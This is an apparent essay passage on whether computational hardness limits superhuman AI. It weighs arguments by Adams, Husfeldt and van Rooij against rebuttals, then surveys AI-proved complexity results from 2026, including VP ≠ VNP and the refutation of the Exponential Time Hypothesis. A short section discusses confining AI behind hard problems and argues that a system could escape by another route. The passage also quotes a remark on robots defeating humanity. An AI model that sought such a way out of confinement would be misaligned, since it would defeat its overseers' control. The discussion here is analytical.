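The argument needs a third premise, that solving the problem requires trying a sizeable share of the N candidates. In black-box search this is a theorem, since t trials succeed with probability at most t/N. For AES keys and SHA-256 preimages it is a well-tested conjecture. For most of the other problems in the previous section's table it is false. Proving that checkers is a draw, for example, involved examining only one position in five million, even though the proof had to cover every move an opponent could make.

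With the third premise, the argument is valid, but the main difficulty is now proving that the problem has no exploitable structure, which the size of N doesn't help to show.

### The argument from complexity classes

A stronger argument is based on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, rather than on the number of candidates. Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can answer. NP is the class in which every "yes" has evidence that a fast method can check. "Is there a round trip through these n cities shorter than 10,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because adding up the length of a proposed route is fast. It is also NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one,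 and most experts believe none exists.

In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, uses hardness to argue against fears of superintelligence. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because it has no technical definition, whereas hardness has one that applies to every possible solver. Planning routes and packing the most valuable items into a bag are both hard in this sense, so a superhuman AI would face the same obstacles as people. Adams also suggests confining AI systems behind hard problems, much as cryptographers do with attackers.

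The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt applies a similar argument to creating a superintelligence. In a review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he imagines a library of all programs up to 10^20 characters long, written with 128 different characters. He accepts that the library probably contains a program far more intelligent than any human. But it holds about 10^(2 × 10^20) programs, so exhaustive search would never find such a program. Husfeldt grants that evolution reached the human brain by small steps, but he thinks nobody knows how to follow such a route, and he considered machine learning an unlikely way to do it.

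Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious claim. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, they say they have formally proved that creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and they conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a decoy.

### Where these arguments fall short

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap between that claim and its proof. The claim is about learning from examples of what people do in various situations, but the proof allows examples from any distribution that a fast program can sample. That includes examples nobody could learn from, such as "situations" that are random blocks of text and "behaviours" that are their encryptions under a secret AES key. Human behaviour is clearly not like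 that, since children learn a good deal of it from other people. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is achievable, but sees fundamental barriers to proving it impossible in this way.

Like the argument from size, the argument from Husfeldt's library leaves out the structure of the search space. If the library had no structure, nobody could write useful programs. Training a neural network is one way to search it. A network with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, and a training run with a million updates visits only a million of them. Each update uses the errors on a few examples to calculate which way to move all billion numbers. Machine learning produced the models that proved the theorems discussed later in this section. It may still not lead to a superintelligence, but the size of the library is no reason to think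 it won't.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, breaks the general argument into premises that must all be true: most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes, the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards. Gwern considers each premise questionable or false.

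Adams's own example of route planning shows that the first link is weak. Programs have found exact solutions to route problems with as many as 85,900 cities, although there are about 10^386,500 possible tours of that many cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, they have come within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. These results don't contradict NP-completeness. If P and NP differ, every fast method must fail on some sets of cities, but those sets may not come up in practice.

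Gwern makes a similar point about chess and Go, which are computationally hard in the same sense as some mathematical problems, yet programs play both games at superhuman levels. The inventor Nathan Myhrvold had contrasted the games, which programs had already mastered, with those problems. He argued that the problems will always be challenging for computers, so people who can work on them need never fear for their jobs.

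An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may see less well than a human worker, but its owner can put barcodes on the floor. Gwern lists ways the NSA has read encrypted data without a mathematical breakthrough, such as intercepting computers in the post, using legal orders to obtain keys and planting weaknesses in software. Adams's proposal to confine AI behind hard problems is open to the same objection, since a system with another way out doesn't have to solve them.

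Settling for an approximate answer is less dependable. An OpenAI model proved the unique games conjecture in autumn 2026, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that this implies many approximations are hard too. One example is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of links. A fast method that guaranteed 88 per cent would mean that P equals NP. Again, the limit applies to the worst case, and programs may do much better on typical networks.

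### What VP ≠ VNP proves

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. For decades, nobody could prove even that. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of it by an AI model.

The theorem is about two sums computed from an n × n table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. There are n! ways to pick n entries with exactly one from each row and each column. Multiplying the entries in each pick and adding the products gives the permanent. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products get a minus sign by a fixed rule. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, computes both for a table with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, getting a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

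If the table uses ones and zeros to record which workers are qualified for which jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to fill every job with a qualified worker. Finding one such assignment is easy, but counting them is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

The determinant and the permanent are both sums of n! terms, but the permanent is far harder to calculate. A program can subtract a multiple of one row from another without changing the determinant, and so turn nearly half the table into zeros, which leaves a single product to calculate. For a 100 × 100 table, this takes fewer than a million arithmetic operations. Subtracting rows changes the permanent, so this method doesn't work for it, and the best known methods need about 2^100 (1.3 × 10^30) operations. If the Bitcoin network did one operation in place of each hash, it would need about 40 years.

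VP contains the formulas that a program can evaluate with a modest number of additions and multiplications, meaning a number that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The determinant is in VP. VNP is a larger class, and the permanent is one of its hardest members, so VP ≠ VNP means that no such program exists for the permanent. Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of

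$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

operations for some constant c. OpenAI's bound is the same except that 5/4 replaces 4/3. Both eventually exceed every fixed power of n, because n^k equals only 2^(k log n). An earlier bound from OpenAI was about n² log log n, hardly more than the number of entries in the table.

Even the new bound is far below the number of operations that any known method needs. If c were 1, the bound would be only about three million operations for a 1,000 × 1,000 table, whereas the best known methods take about 2^1000. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular permanent is too hard for physical computers to compute.

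### Why P versus NP is still open

VP ≠ VNP applies only to programs that add and multiply. Real computers can also inspect the individual bits of a number, and Fortnow warns that this may make them much more powerful. For example, one can test whether a formula made of additions and multiplications is always zero by trying random numbers, because a formula that isn't always zero is rarely zero at a random point. Random trials are less reliable for a formula made of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, since they can easily miss the one input in 2^n that makes it true, and deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete. The theorem also concerns counting solutions, which could be hard even if finding one were easy.

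Fortnow concluded that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". OpenAI then released its proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had never expected a lower bound of that kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. A day after Fortnow's conclusion, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". The VP ≠ VNP proofs end with diagonalization, which constructs something guaranteed to differ from everything on a list. Aaronson says this should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier.

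A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't show that any cipher is secure, although Adams's essay treats complexity theory as the reason to trust cryptography. Such a proof would show that every fast method fails on some instances, while a cipher has to resist attack for nearly every key. If only one key in a trillion were hard to find, P and NP could still differ, but attackers could read almost everything. Cryptographers therefore need one-way functions, whose existence is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

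Lattice encryption shows how wide the gap can be. OpenAI has proved that in a lattice of n dimensions, it is NP-hard to find a lattice point whose distance from a given target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the minimum. In 1,000 dimensions that factor is about 1.017, so the theorem covers only answers within about 1.7 per cent of the best. Lattice encryption is secure only if much cruder answers are also hard to find, and nobody has proved that finding those is NP-hard.

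Adams also writes that P = NP would break all practical cryptography, but whether it would depends on how many steps the resulting algorithms take. A method that takes n^10 steps counts as fast, even though it needs 10^30 steps when n is 1,000. Another method could take only about 22,000 steps when n is 100,000 and still count as slow, because its step count grows as 1.0001^n.

### Hardness conjectures that failed

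Proofs of hardness are rare, so most claims about computational limits rest on conjectures. Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reviews four of them. In autumn 2026, AI models proved the unique games conjecture and refuted the other three. The last column of the table ignores constant factors.

| Problem | Conjectured minimum | New method | Saving when n is a million |
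|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM: do any three of n whole numbers add up to zero? | about n² | n^1.9992 | 1.1% |
| APSP: the shortest routes between all pairs of n places | about n³ | n^2.9995 | 0.7% |
| 3-SAT with n variables (the Exponential Time Hypothesis) | 2^(cn) for some c | 2^(n log log n/√log n), roughly | none |

Two years earlier, Gasarch had listed the reasons for believing the three that failed. The main one was that many people had looked for faster methods and found none. Confidence in AES rests largely on the same kind of evidence.

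However, the new methods hardly change what anyone can compute. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the algorithm's settings that it still searches exhaustively on every 3-SAT puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger one. Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result gives nothing new for route planning, because rewriting a route problem as a 3-SAT puzzle adds too many variables. Later versions may be more useful, and Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that a simpler refutation appeared within a month.

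### Successes are a selected sample

Chess, proteins and the Riemann hypothesis don't show that every search has a shortcut either. These cases are famous because somebody succeeded. Every famous success has a shortcut that a capable solver could find, whether 90 per cent of important problems have one or only 1 per cent do, so we can't tell from a list of successes which share is right.

Estimating s requires a list of problems drawn up before anyone knew which would be solved. The closest example is the list of open mathematical problems that OpenAI gave its model in 2026. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) puts the success rate at under 10 per cent. That rate is a rough minimum for s on that list, since the model may have missed some shortcuts. But the list is unusual because it contains only problems that interested mathematicians and that they had failed to solve.

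Some problems have been selected for being easier to solve before anyone tries to solve them. Chess became popular partly because people can learn to judge its positions. If every position were as baffling as the endgame that takes 517 moves to win, few people would play chess. Natural selection eliminated proteins that fold too slowly, and AI researchers prefer problems with plenty of data and a clear score.

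Strategically important problems arise in a world with regular physical laws, where similar molecules tend to behave alike, so they aren't a random sample of all conceivable problems. A new drug target probably has more structure than a random landscape, but it may have less than the examples that made AI famous.

### Ceilings and diminishing returns

A ceiling is a level of performance that no amount of effort can exceed. With diminishing returns, each gain takes more effort than the last, but further gains remain possible.

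Some ceilings are certain, such as the one in checkers, where even a perfect player can't beat another perfect player. Another is the lower bound of 9/4 on the exponent for matrix multiplication. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) of never having considered that somebody might prove it. Aaronson describes a third, for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about N log N steps for N measurements, and OpenAI has proved that the minimum is close to N√(log N) for programs that use only linear operations. For a million measurements, a perfect method of this type would be only about 4.5 times faster, ignoring constant factors. But the last two ceilings limit only how quickly a solver can get the answer.

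Diminishing returns are much more common than a ceiling. Often each equal gain requires multiplying computing by the same factor. Naam's chemistry argument describes diminishing returns rather than a ceiling. Gwern objects that it assumes a fixed supply of computing, when a capable agent could acquire more.

Diminishing returns can still give a large advantage in a contest. In the Stockfish test, each doubling of computing added about 60 Elo points, enough to raise the expected score against an equal opponent from 50 to 59 per cent. If that continued for ten doublings, a program with about a thousand times as much computing would score 97 per cent. The real figure would be lower, since the gain per doubling shrinks in longer searches. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity, because they would "merely need to be smarter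 than us".

Key search has diminishing returns too, since each doubling of computing covers one more bit of key length. A thousand times more computing would raise the Bitcoin network's chance of finding an AES-128 key in a year from about one in ten billion to one in ten million. In chess, the same increase for one side would make an even match lopsided, but a codebreaker who has searched one ten-millionth of the keys without success still can't read any of the message.
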